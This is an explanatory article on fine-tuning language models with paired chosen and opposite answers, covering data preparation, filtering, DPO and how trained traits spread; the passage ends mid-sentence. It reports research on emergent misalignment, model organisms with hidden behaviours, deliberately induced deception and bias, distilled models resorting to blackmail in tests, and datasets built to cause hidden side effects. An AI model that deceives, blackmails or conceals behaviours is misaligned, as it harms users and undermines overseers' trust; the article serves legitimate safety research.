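# Supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers from paired response fields, and how far the trained behaviour spreads

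## What the method does and what counts as generalisation

Supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers is a way of changing how a language model behaves. A developer collects questions, stores two or more written answers to each, decides which kind of answer the model ought to give, and trains the model to reproduce that kind. The stored questions and answers make up a question bank. One record in such a bank might look like this (the example is constructed):

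| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | My landlord wants me out in two weeks and I have no idea where to start. |
| Caring answer | Two weeks is very little time, and I'm sorry you have to deal with this. Before you pack anything, find out whether the notice is valid, because many tenancies require longer. A tenants' advice line can often tell you the same day. Do you have somewhere to stay if it goes badly? |
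| Indifferent answer | Check the notice period in your lease. Look at rental listings and book a van. |

Both answers contain usable advice, but only one shows interest in the person asking. For a developer who wants a caring model, the caring answer is the target field. Training presents the question and raises the probability that the model continues with that answer. The indifferent answer is the opposite field, which this method leaves out of training, so training provides no signal that it is worse. A developer who wanted an indifferent model could use the same bank with the two fields swapped.

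Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, built question banks in almost exactly this format for 24 traits, including honesty and caring about the user. Each question had a matched pair of reference answers, one showing the trait strongly and the other weakly. For each trait, they fine-tuned on 50 of the strong answers and kept at least 100 other questions for testing. For seven traits, they also did separate training runs on the weak answers. The two smaller models in the study were trained for one pass through the data, and the largest for three, because a single pass had no measurable effect on it.

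The format has no settled name, so finding evidence means searching by how the datasets were built. Hunter and colleagues refer to paired high- and low-expression responses. The training sets in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), a study of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, come in "dark" versions and in "light" versions that answer the same items the opposite way. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) calls the two answers a "contrastive pair" and uses both in training. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) has "character-conditioned" datasets, in which GPT-5 wrote thousands of answers under one fixed character instruction.

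### What fine-tuning changes in a chat model

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It does this using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers first set by training the model to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining). A chat model is a language model that developers have trained further to answer users as an assistant instead of just continuing the text.

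Researchers often describe this manner as a persona. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that can be described briefly in ordinary language, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic" (given to flattery and uncritical agreement). This definition concerns outputs and implies nothing about an inner life. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes the "AI assistant" persona of commercial chat models as one that developers aim for but under-specify, which is one reason there is room to shape it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, use "default persona" to mean the helpful assistant that appears when the model has not been instructed to behave otherwise.

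Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from such a model. For each record in turn, the training program feeds in a question followed by the target answer, measures how improbable each token of the answer was under the model, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) follows the usual practice of counting only the answer's tokens towards the error, so the model is not trained to write questions.

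A developer can also ask for a caring tone in a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, but that works only while the instruction is there. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which are used in every conversation. The weights changed by fifty housing examples also compute answers about cooking, tax or Python. The change will therefore probably not stay confined to housing questions, though it may not spread in the form the developer hoped for.

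Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, and many of the experiments use a cheaper technique. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the formula for a single weight matrix W₀ with d rows and d′ columns:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d′ columns, and training changes only these two matrices. The rank r is much smaller than d or d′, and α is a constant the user picks to set the size of the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million parameters. At rank 32, the setting Hunter and colleagues used, LoRA adjusts about 262,000, or 1.6% of that. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA can reduce the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

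The product BA is added to the weights whatever the input, so even this small correction can affect the model's answers on any subject. Its low rank restricts only the form the change can take.

### How a judge model produces a behaviour rate

To find out whether the training worked, researchers ask the model many questions and classify its answers. People could do the classifying, but researchers mostly use a second language model, called the judge model, and give it written criteria.

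For medical advice, Mukherjee and colleagues took 256 prompts, sampled answers from the fine-tuned model, and passed each question and answer to a judge that labelled the answer safe, unsafe or degenerate. The behaviour rate is the share of answers that show the behaviour, so 64 unsafe answers out of 256 would give a rate of 25%. The rate is a somewhat noisy estimate because the model samples its words at random from the probabilities it computes, so the same question can get a caring answer once and a brusque one the next time. The degenerate label is for gibberish, which a badly fine-tuned model may produce and which is neither safe nor unsafe advice. The researchers discarded any evaluation in which a quarter or more of the answers were degenerate.

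Caring comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no label doesn't record. Hunter and colleagues first checked whether each answer gave any evidence about the trait, then had their judge score it from 0 to 100. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses the same scale in its judge prompt. These scores can be averaged just as yes-or-no labels can, since a behaviour rate is the average of scores that are all either 0 or 1.

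To check the judge's scores, Hunter and colleagues had a second model re-score 1,200 of their answers. The two judges' rankings correlated at 0.92 overall and between 0.69 and 0.95 for individual traits, so some traits are harder to score than others. They compared the judge with human raters only in spot-checks. Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than it looks, since both might reward the same sympathetic phrases whether or not the advice served the user. The measured rate of a behaviour also depends on the criteria used to score it.

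### Four outcomes to keep apart

Mukherjee and colleagues count a domain as out-of-domain if the training set does not represent it. If the bank contains only housing questions, housing is in-domain, and cooking, grief and Python are all out-of-domain.

The least interesting outcome is repetition, where the model is given the landlord question word for word and returns the stored caring answer or something very close to it. This shows little beyond the fact that the training ran. Repetition can also contaminate a test meant to measure something broader. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* added a system prompt meant to discourage the model from sticking too closely to the training items, because narrow fine-tuning can encourage a model to reproduce patterns specific to its training data.

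The next level is behaviour on new questions from the same domain. For example, a tenant writes that the landlord is refusing to return a deposit, which no question in the bank covers, and the model responds with the same kind of concern. Researchers can measure this with held-out questions, such as the hundred or more per trait in Hunter and colleagues' study.

Transfer is the behaviour appearing in another domain where it is relevant. For example, a model trained to answer tenancy problems with care also answers with care when a user has just failed a driving test for the third time. Bad behaviour can transfer too. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe answers to medical questions and found that the models then gave unsafe do-it-yourself advice. Transfer does not always happen. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*,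 trained a small model on worked mathematics problems with boxed final answers. On questions outside mathematics, such as requests for gift ideas, the model boxed its answer only 10.3% of the time.

Leakage means changes that the training should not have caused. The trained behaviour might appear where it doesn't belong, as when a model offers condolences to someone who wants a list sorted in Python. A behaviour that the bank did not target might also change. When Hunter and colleagues trained models to be more cooperative, the models also complied more with harmful requests. General competence can suffer too. Wang and colleagues compared two models that showed an implanted quirk equally often, about 71% of the time. One responded normally to ordinary chat queries and the other repeated itself, a difference that could not be detected from the behaviour rate alone. The best-known form of leakage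 is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples produces broadly harmful behaviour.

Whether a trained behaviour's spread counts as transfer or leakage depends on what the developer wanted, which no measurement can determine. De la Fuente and Conmy counted a boxed answer to a gift question as a success because they were using boxes to stand in for properties a company might want everywhere, though they granted that nobody would normally want every answer in a box. In another experiment, they trained a model to give weight to animal suffering but did not want this to affect unrelated tasks. When asked to set up automated testing for a software project, the model gave a normal technical answer without mentioning animals, as intended. Traits also overlap. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their 24 traits are intrinsically related, so part of what they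 measure as a side effect is the trained trait under another name.

A behaviour can also spread across system prompts, not only across subjects. Zhao and colleagues describe how OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona prompt, and mentions of goblins afterwards appeared in conversations under other prompts. They then trained models to mention goblins under one system prompt at a time and tested them under others. The habit spread widely from some training prompts, including "You are a helpful assistant", but stayed confined to others.

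### Why developers and researchers use it

The simplest reason to use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is to give a model a trait that its developer wants. AI companies encourage qualities such as curiosity and thoughtfulness through what *Open Character Training* calls character training, which can include SFT. The importance of SFT relative to other training stages probably varies by developer. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 post by Google DeepMind researchers, describes applying the company's SFT data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. These models scored remarkably close to the finished products on safety-relevant tests. The researchers warn against extending this result to other model families. They also used Gemini's general SFT mixture, so the result shows that SFT can produce much of a model's behaviour but is only weak evidence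 about the effect of paired answers in particular.

Developers who train a model for a trait rely on transfer, because nobody can write an example for every situation the model will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic's Claude models. It reports that training a model on ethical dilemmas built to resemble a particular test reduced misconduct on that test, but held-out audits showed no such improvement. Training on a much smaller set of chats, in which the model advised a user who faced a dilemma, worked as well on the test and better on a broader assessment, even though the test had the model acting on its own with tools and the chats involved no tools. The chats differed from the dilemmas in more than subject, so the comparison does not show which difference produced the better result.

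Other researchers train models to have a known trait, often a bad one, to test whether their methods can detect it. They call these models model organisms, after the animals used in biology labs. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of them in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that the model does not disclose when asked. Leakage, where the trained behaviour appears outside its intended conditions, spoils a model organism. Wang and colleagues trained models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, then measured how often the biased answer appeared with and without that detail in the case description. A usable model gives the biased answer often when the detail is present and rarely when it is removed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that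 narrow training leaves traces in a model's internal activations that researchers can use to work out what the training was about. These traces may make detection methods look better than they are.

The third use is to study generalisation itself. A bank with matched answers suits this well because a researcher can keep the questions fixed, change the trait, and see what else changes. Small, artificial behaviours such as boxing an answer also work because they are easy to train and score.

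The subject is hard because the training data nearly always fits several rules at once. A bank of caring answers about housing is consistent with caring about the user, with caring about tenants, and with opening every reply with a sympathetic sentence. These rules lead to different answers only on questions that are not in the bank. Training on boxed answers mostly affected answers in mathematics, while training on unsafe medical advice also led to unsafe advice about home repairs, even though both raised the probability of given answers to given questions. The question is what decides how a model behaves on subjects its training questions do not cover.

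## From a question bank to a training file

How far the trained behaviour spreads depends partly on how the developer turns the question bank into a training file before training. The conversion takes a few dozen lines of code. Most problems come from which answers the developer includes and from unintended properties of those answers.

### One record, step by step

Suppose the bank that holds the landlord question has grown to 620 records on 12 subjects. Each record has an identifier, a subject label, a question, a caring answer and an indifferent answer. The caring answer is again the target. The code selects it by a single field name, and using the indifferent answer's field name instead would reverse the trait in every example.

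The question becomes the user's turn in a conversation, and the target answer becomes the assistant's turn. Everything else in the record stays in the bank. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which documents a model trained partly on a larger model's outputs, describes the same conversion on a much bigger scale. The model's developers put every example into one conversational format, dropped operational metadata that the larger model had never seen, and rejected examples that were malformed or that the software could not turn into tokens.

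If every training example opens with a system prompt telling the model to be caring, the model may learn only to be caring when told to, which most chat models can already do. The landlord record therefore has no system prompt. The tests should still include several, because whether a habit spreads beyond the system prompt it was trained with can depend on the prompt, as the goblin experiments of Zhao and colleagues showed.

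Next, the developer removes duplicates. Another record in the bank begins "Landlord says I've got 14 days to get out, what do I do first?" A search for identical text would miss it, so the developer compares questions by shared words or by a numerical measure of similar meaning. If one version went into training and the other into the test set, the test would partly measure how well the model repeats answers from training. Dropping 20 near-copies leaves 600 records, 50 on each subject.

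The developer next sets test questions aside. Many studies hold out only individual questions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 20 questions to extract a trait from a model and another 20 to evaluate it. Because both sets can cover the same subjects, measuring transfer requires holding out whole subjects. The developer therefore removes all 100 records on exams and bereavement, plus ten questions from each of the other ten subjects (another 100). The remaining 400 records, including the landlord record, form the training set.

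A judge model checks the target answers of those 400. *Persona Matters* (2026) kept an answer only if the judge gave it at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the trait and for coherence. *The Assistant Axis* applies a related test to whole traits, keeping those for which encouraging and discouraging prompts produced scores at least 50 points apart. The judge needs the entire answer, because training uses all of it. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes coding data where an automatic checker ran only the code block, so unrelated text after a correct program passed the check and became part of the training target.

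If the landlord answer had opened with "Speaking as a caring assistant", the judge should have rejected it, and the developer could have sampled another. Suppose the judge rejects 30 other answers. It makes sense to filter only the training portion, because dropping test questions that the answer-writing model handled badly would make the test easier.

The program writes the remaining 370 examples to a file, one per line. The landlord record has become this:

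```json
{"prompt": "My landlord wants me out in two weeks and I have no idea where to start.", "completion": "Two weeks is very little time, and I'm sorry you have to deal with this. Before you pack anything, find out whether the notice is valid, because many tenancies require longer. A tenants' advice line can often tell you the same day. Do you have somewhere to stay if it goes badly?"}
```

The training software adds the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

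### Lettered answers and written ones

The best-known banks with a marked answer come from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022). Each record has a question, an answer marked as matching a behaviour, and an answer marked as not matching it. Perez and colleagues built the records to test models, and other researchers later reused them for training. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) counts 154 datasets in the collection, on subjects from narcissism to interest in science. In one record on corrigibility (willingness to be corrected or changed), the developers ask the model to consent to a change that would make it use more slang. The model can choose option A to consent or option B to refuse.

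Fine-tuning on such a record means training the model to produce "(A)". One advantage over written answers is that the two possible targets are single letters, so they cannot differ in length or warmth. One letter could still be right more often than the other, so researchers randomise the order, though that may not be enough. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that interventions on a model worked better when the matching answer was in a particular position, or was "Yes" rather than "No", even though the data were balanced. Those interventions added a vector to the model's internal activations instead of fine-tuning it, so the result suggests only that fine-tuning might have the same problem.

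The drawback is that a letter contains no example of how a corrigible or caring answer reads. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested whether training on letters carries over to writing. They took most of their questions from the human-written part of the same collection and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on seven behaviours, once towards each behaviour and once away from it. They then gave the models 50 held-out multiple-choice questions per behaviour, and open questions whose answers GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10. Four of the fourteen runs show how varied the results were:

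| Training direction | Probability of the letter showing the behaviour | Free-text score for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Towards corrigibility | 0.64 → 0.93 | 2.82 → 6.49 |
| Away from hallucination (making things up) | 0.81 → 0.32 | 3.28 → 3.96 |
| Away from refusal | 0.74 → 0.00 | 4.62 → 4.34 |
| Towards sycophancy | 0.69 → 0.48 | 0.58 → 0.00 |

Corrigibility carried over well from letters to open questions. This makes some sense, because a model that has just given a letter usually goes on to justify it, so the choice of letter affects the writing. The sycophancy run failed even on letters, with the trained model choosing the sycophantic option on only 44% of held-out questions, so it is weak evidence of a gap between formats, although Panickssery and colleagues present it as the case that failed to generalise. Hallucination and refusal are better evidence, since both runs changed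 the letters a great deal and the writing hardly at all, or slightly in the wrong direction. The researchers did not tune their training settings, and the model is old, so these results cannot establish how often training on letters fails. They are still reason enough to train on written answers when the aim is to change how a model writes.

### Ways of writing the answers

Developers rarely write hundreds of answers by hand. They usually sample them from a model with an extra instruction in its prompt, such as "show concern for the person". They then leave that instruction out of the training file, so each example pairs the question alone with a caring answer.

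In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) generated about 10,000 system prompts that induce deception in Claude Sonnet 3.7. One has the model act as a car technician who downplays serious faults. To get an honest answer, they added an instruction to be honest, asked the model whether it had any deceptive goals, and sampled a confession. The training example kept the technician prompt but left out the added instruction. They got lies in answer to the same kind of question by replacing that instruction with an order to deny everything. One model can therefore write both the honest and the dishonest answer in a record, so that both fields have the same author.

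The hidden instruction can leak into the answer. To prevent this, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues told the model not to mention the instruction and banned the phrase "I aim to". In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the model that wrote the answers had the correct diagnosis in its input and referred to it in phrases of the form "ground truth is X". The model trained on those answers used the same phrases at test time, when it had no diagnosis to refer to. After the researchers filtered them out of the training data, the phrases appeared in 3 of 2,000 answers.

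In critique and revision, a model writes an ordinary draft, criticises it against a written standard, such as whether it shows any interest in how the person is coping, and then rewrites it. Anthropic used this procedure in constitutional AI, a training method it introduced in 2022. The developer trains on the revision and can put the draft in the opposite field, since the same model wrote both in answer to the same question.

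A third method rewrites a finished answer but keeps its main content. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues had a model rewrite honest confessions in a formal third-person voice, decorated with pictures made of punctuation marks. Other researchers have made ordinary answers warmer in much the same way. Rewriting suits traits of style, but it cannot turn a lie into an honest answer, because that requires changing the content.

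*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* found that training on answers written by a different model can lower the fine-tuned model's general capability.

### What the model can learn besides the trait

The landlord record is flawed because its caring answer has 52 words and its indifferent answer has 15. The caring answer also opens with sympathy, ends with a question and gives better advice. If the whole bank follows this pattern, a model could fit the training file by learning to write about fifty words and finish with a question. Anything constant in the target field is a possible confound, such as length, tone, layout or the writer's habits.

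*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compares models ("students") trained on answers that different models ("teachers") wrote to identical prompts. Each student's reasoning was close in length to its teacher's. The students scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on a test of learning from supplied documents, and the strongest teacher's student scored lowest. The best available model is therefore not automatically the best one to write the answers in a target field.

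A matched opposite field helps to expose confounds, first of all before training. The developer can compare the two fields for average length, frequent opening words, number of questions and so on. Where they differ in something irrelevant, someone rewrites one side. A better indifferent answer for the landlord record would be:

> I'd check whether the notice is valid before packing, because many tenancies require more than two weeks' notice. A tenants' advice line can often confirm this the same day. I'd also arrange somewhere else to stay in case the notice is valid and you have to move.

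This has 51 words and gives the same advice. It still lacks the closing question, and it is up to the developer to decide whether that question is a confound or part of being caring.

Lengthening the indifferent answer does not change the training file. The benefit comes from training a second model on the indifferent field with the same settings. Suppose that everything the two fields share changes some measured quantity by *s*, and that care changes it by *t* in one direction and indifference by *t* in the other. Then

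caring run = *s* + *t*, indifferent run = *s* − *t*

and half the difference between the runs gives *t*. If refusals of harmful requests fell by 6 percentage points in the caring run and by 4 in the indifferent run, *s* would be −5 and *t* would be −1, so care would have had little to do with it. The symmetry is only an approximation, because a chat model that is already fairly caring has more room to move towards indifference. And any difference that still accompanies the trait, like length in the original record, ends up in *t*.

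A second run also helps separate the effects of the trait from those of fine-tuning in general. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can erode a model's safety training. If the question bank has no opposite field, the second run can use a neutral one. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), for example, includes a teacher that follows the same procedure as the others but has no trait.

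Subtracting one trained model from another can reveal learned style directly. In *A balloon effect* (2026), the difference between a model trained to dislike an animal and one trained to like it included general words of dislike, such as "unpleasant" and "avoid", whichever animal was involved. This style also appeared in the models' outputs. The subtraction cancelled only what the two sets of answers had in common, so it left the style learned along with the trait.

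### A file with the wrong answers in it

Some failures are much simpler. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues released their honesty data with their study, but Samuel Marks, a co-author, later disclosed that the file `goal_honesty_data.jsonl` consisted entirely of dishonest answers. Helena Casademunt had spotted the mistake. The team checked and did not believe it had used the wrong data in its own experiments, and it corrected the link.

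Anyone who used the file to train a model to be honest would have been training it to be dishonest. A format check cannot catch this error, because dishonest answers are formatted just as correctly as honest ones. Reading ten random lines would have caught it, as would running the judge on the finished file and not only on the candidate answers.

### Why filtering often fails to remove a trait

Unwanted traits that come from the answer-writing model are harder to deal with. In several experiments from 2026, deleting the examples that showed such a trait had surprisingly little effect.

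In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model whose training data are public, on about 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviours that appeared, including bold text, even-handed framing and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they scored every training example with a judge model and several methods that examine the model's internals, then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and trained again. For every behaviour except refusal, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet after 10% were removed, the retrained model used the phrase no less often. Stripping the bold marks from the training data did not reduce bolding either.

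Filtering can still work when a trait comes from one recognisable source. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which produce emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless ones. Removing the 6,000 examples that the judge rated worst cut the misalignment rate from 18.7% to zero, while random removal cut it only to 13.9%.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the other behaviours they measured were already in the model as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on chat data brings the persona out. In support, they report that training the model on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours, though not refusal. One weakness is that their cheap training run produced answers usable as an assistant's replies only 49% of the time, against 98% for the published model, so some of the measured "behaviour" may just be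 the difference between answering and rambling.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested seven explanations by replacing answers as well as deleting them. The team fine-tuned a pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training set. When trained on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, but when trained on OLMo's original answers, it largely did neither. Switching to OLMo's answers for only the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date removed the date confusion, while deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Similarly, switching to OLMo's answers for 540 role-play prompts removed the blackmail, while deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

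Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found the same pattern with openly available models. Training an Nvidia model on answers from Google's Gemma raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play examples from the 20,000 training examples left the rate at 26%. Keeping those examples but replacing their answers with ones from a model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7%.

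These results narrow down the explanations without settling on one:

- **Faint traces.** The remaining examples may show the trait too mildly for a judge to notice. Conmy trained another model on Gemma's answers and tested it for expressions of distress. Combining several judge passes doubled the number of deleted examples but lowered the score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale. That fits a trait spread thinly across the data, though it doesn't prove it.
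- **Subliminal learning.** A trait can pass through data unrelated to it in meaning, such as lists of numbers. Anthropic reports that this fails when teacher and student have different base models. Google DeepMind's and Conmy's pairs did have different ones, so it is an unlikely explanation here.
- **Personas.** The student may infer what kind of assistant would write the remaining answers, and adopt its other traits too. A crude version, in which the student takes itself to be Gemma and behaves as Gemma is known to, did not survive testing. Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google, and the student stopped identifying as Gemma but was just as distressed. Google DeepMind also found that its three Gemini traits responded differently to the same changes, which counts against a single "Gemini" persona.
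- **Gaps in the data.** Once the relevant examples are gone, nothing in the file determines what the model should do in such cases, and it falls back on what it learned in pretraining or on the rest of the data. This would explain why a replacement works better than a deletion.

The gap explanation seems the most useful for someone preparing a question bank, even if it is incomplete. Where possible, replacing a bad target answer with a better one is preferable to deleting the record.

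Results from a single filtering experiment warrant some caution because training runs vary. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), one student's rate of destructive actions rose from 8.8% to 27.8% after the researchers removed one of 1,200 examples. They attributed the increase to randomness between runs.

Careful reading can also miss side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers were tested on a sample of 64, and in 63% of trials they correctly identified a behaviour the data would induce, against 50% for guessing. A frontier language model scored 86% on the same sample. The search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so an ordinary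 bank of caring answers is probably easier to judge. Asking a strong model to predict a file's side effects takes little compute compared with training on the file.

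## What training on one field teaches, and what the other field adds

SFT adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a prompt x and a target answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the set of weights that training can change. The sum covers only the answer's tokens, because the software masks the prompt's tokens. A token with probability 0.5 under the model adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so most of the loss comes from low-probability tokens.

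### What the loss leaves out

This formula doesn't include the indifferent answer. That answer can still lose probability, since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, but so can every other alternative to the target. Suppose that at the first word of the landlord answer the model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.30, "Check" 0.10 and the target word "Two" 0.02. A training step lowers the score of each non-target word in proportion to its current probability, regardless of what kind of answer the word begins. It therefore lowers the score of "I'm" three times as much as that of "Check", even though "Check" opens the indifferent answer and "I'm" may begin a caring one, such as "I'm sorry to hear that".

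In practice other caring answers fare better than this, because the model computes similar answers in similar ways. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how individual training examples change a network's predictions, describes the upward pull of SFT as local, meaning that making one answer more likely also makes answers close to it more likely. But answers can also be close because they share wording. The improved indifferent answer to the landlord question shares much of its advice with the caring one, so training on the caring answer could make both more likely.

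The loss also has no term for any prompt outside the file. If the file covers only housing, answers about bereavement change only because the same weights compute them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which concerns models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula for this. After one small training step on prompt x and answer y, the log-probabilities for another prompt x′ change by approximately

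Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output scores on the trained prompt, and η is the step size. K measures how far the scores on the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and A converts a change in scores into a change in log-probabilities. If K were zero, training on housing would not affect bereavement. The formula applies directly only to the first token of an answer, and the researchers used it only for that token.

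### One subject, two explanations

A constructed example shows why K matters so much. Suppose a model can give only a caring or an indifferent answer, and that on subject d the log-odds of the caring one are

log-odds(d) = −1.386 + g + s_d

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so −1.386 corresponds to a probability of 0.20. The term g is a general tendency to be caring that applies to every subject, and s_d applies only to subject d. Both start at zero, and the developer trains only on housing questions.

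The loss for a caring answer is −log p, and increasing the log-odds reduces it at a rate of 1 − p, or 0.8. Since g and s_housing enter the log-odds in the same way, each has the same gradient of 0.8. One step of size 1 gives:

| Subject | Log-odds after the step | Probability of a caring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | −1.386 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.214 | 0.55 |
| Any other | −1.386 + 0.8 = −0.586 | 0.36 |

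The two terms go on growing together if training continues. By the time housing reaches 0.99, every other subject stands at 0.83.

The loss on housing depends only on the sum of g and s_housing, so this result isn't evidence that the model has learned what the data were about. Putting the whole 1.6 into g would bring every subject to 0.55, while putting it all into s_housing would leave the others at 0.20. Both would fit the training file equally well, so data from a single domain can't determine which term the developer meant.

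How much of the shift is general and how much is specific to the trained subject depends on the model's existing structure and how training changes it. Suppose pretraining had left a stronger general feature for kindness, so that g counted double in the formula. Its gradient would double to 1.6, and its contribution to the log-odds would double again to 3.2. One step would then take housing to 0.93 and every other subject to 0.86. Training on more subjects also makes more of the shift general. With ten subjects in equal shares, g receives gradient from all the data and each s_d from only a tenth of it, so ten elevenths of the shift on a trained subject is general. Even then, a tendency to be caring on only those ten subjects would fit the training data just as well.

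The example leaves out a lot. A real model has a very large number of overlapping features, some of which concern length or tone, and K changes as the weights change. Real subjects also differ in how close they are to each other (eviction is presumably closer to debt than to Python), and researchers have to measure this. The example also allows only two answers, so its model can't drift towards a third, such as gibberish.

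### The opposite field as a control and in a preference loss

The simplest way to use the opposite field is to train the control model described earlier on the indifferent answers, with the same settings. Comparing the two models can mislead, as the two-term example shows. The model starts with a 0.20 chance of being caring, so the indifferent answer is already likely and its gradient is only 0.2 per term. One step lowers the housing log-odds by 0.4, whereas the caring run raised them by 1.6. Splitting these changes into a shared part and a trait part gives a shared effect of 0.6, although the example contains none. A fairer comparison would train each model until its own behaviour had moved by a similar amount.

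Developers can also put both answers into one loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known way of doing this, usually shortened to DPO. With y⁺ for the target answer and y⁻ for the opposite one, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The constant β controls how strongly a given change in the bracket affects the loss. The bracket measures how much the target answer has gained on the opposite one, so whatever raises both answers equally earns nothing. This makes DPO better suited than SFT to picking out the difference between the two fields, including any accidental difference such as length.

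Pairing the answers gives the model more information about which behaviour to learn, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity about which subjects the behaviour should apply to. In the two-term example, the bracket is g + s_housing, and the two terms again get equal gradients.

Because the DPO loss depends only on a difference, it can fall even as the target answer becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probability of the caring answer drops by 5 while that of the indifferent answer drops by 20. The DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, although the caring answer is now about 150 times less probable and the SFT loss would have risen by 5. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the rejected answer's probability approaches zero and the model can minimise the loss whatever happens to the chosen answer.

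*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked average log-probabilities on 500 coding examples. SFT steadily raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, while DPO gradually lowered it for both the preferred and rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that the lost probability moves to the outputs the model already gave the highest probability. In one experiment, a model was trained with ten passes of SFT and then with DPO. During DPO, nearly every tracked answer lost probability, including random ones that had never been in training. The exception was a sequence built from the model's most likely token at each position, which need not be grammatical. Models in this state can get stuck repeating a phrase such as "thank you for using me".

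The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already improbable, so *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the part of the update that lowers the probability of such answers and leaves the rest unchanged. This is a reason not to fill the opposite field of a question bank with exaggeratedly cold replies that the model would never have written.

*From r to Q* (2024) gives a less alarming account of the same decline. It shows mathematically that DPO should lower the probability of the chosen answers if the model has already had SFT on them. In its experiments without that earlier SFT, the probability of the chosen answers showed little overall trend and stayed higher than under the frozen copy. The two accounts are compatible because this one concerns the average change, while the other concerns where the lost probability goes.

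As a remedy, the thesis proposes SFT on both answers, followed by DPO to make the opposite one less likely again. Because the opposite answer is no longer improbable when DPO begins, pushing it down does less damage elsewhere. After two to six passes of DPO, ChatGPT, as judge, preferred the resulting models to the ordinary pipeline's in 65 to 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 52 to 60%. The drawback is that if the opposite answer is dangerous, the first stage teaches it and the second may not fully undo that.

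### Steering with the difference between the fields

A developer can also use the pairs without changing any weights. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token. Panickssery and colleagues built their method, contrastive activation addition, on the difference between the activations for the two answers. For N questions pᵢ, each with a matching answer cᵢ⁺ and an opposite answer cᵢ⁻, they computed at layer L

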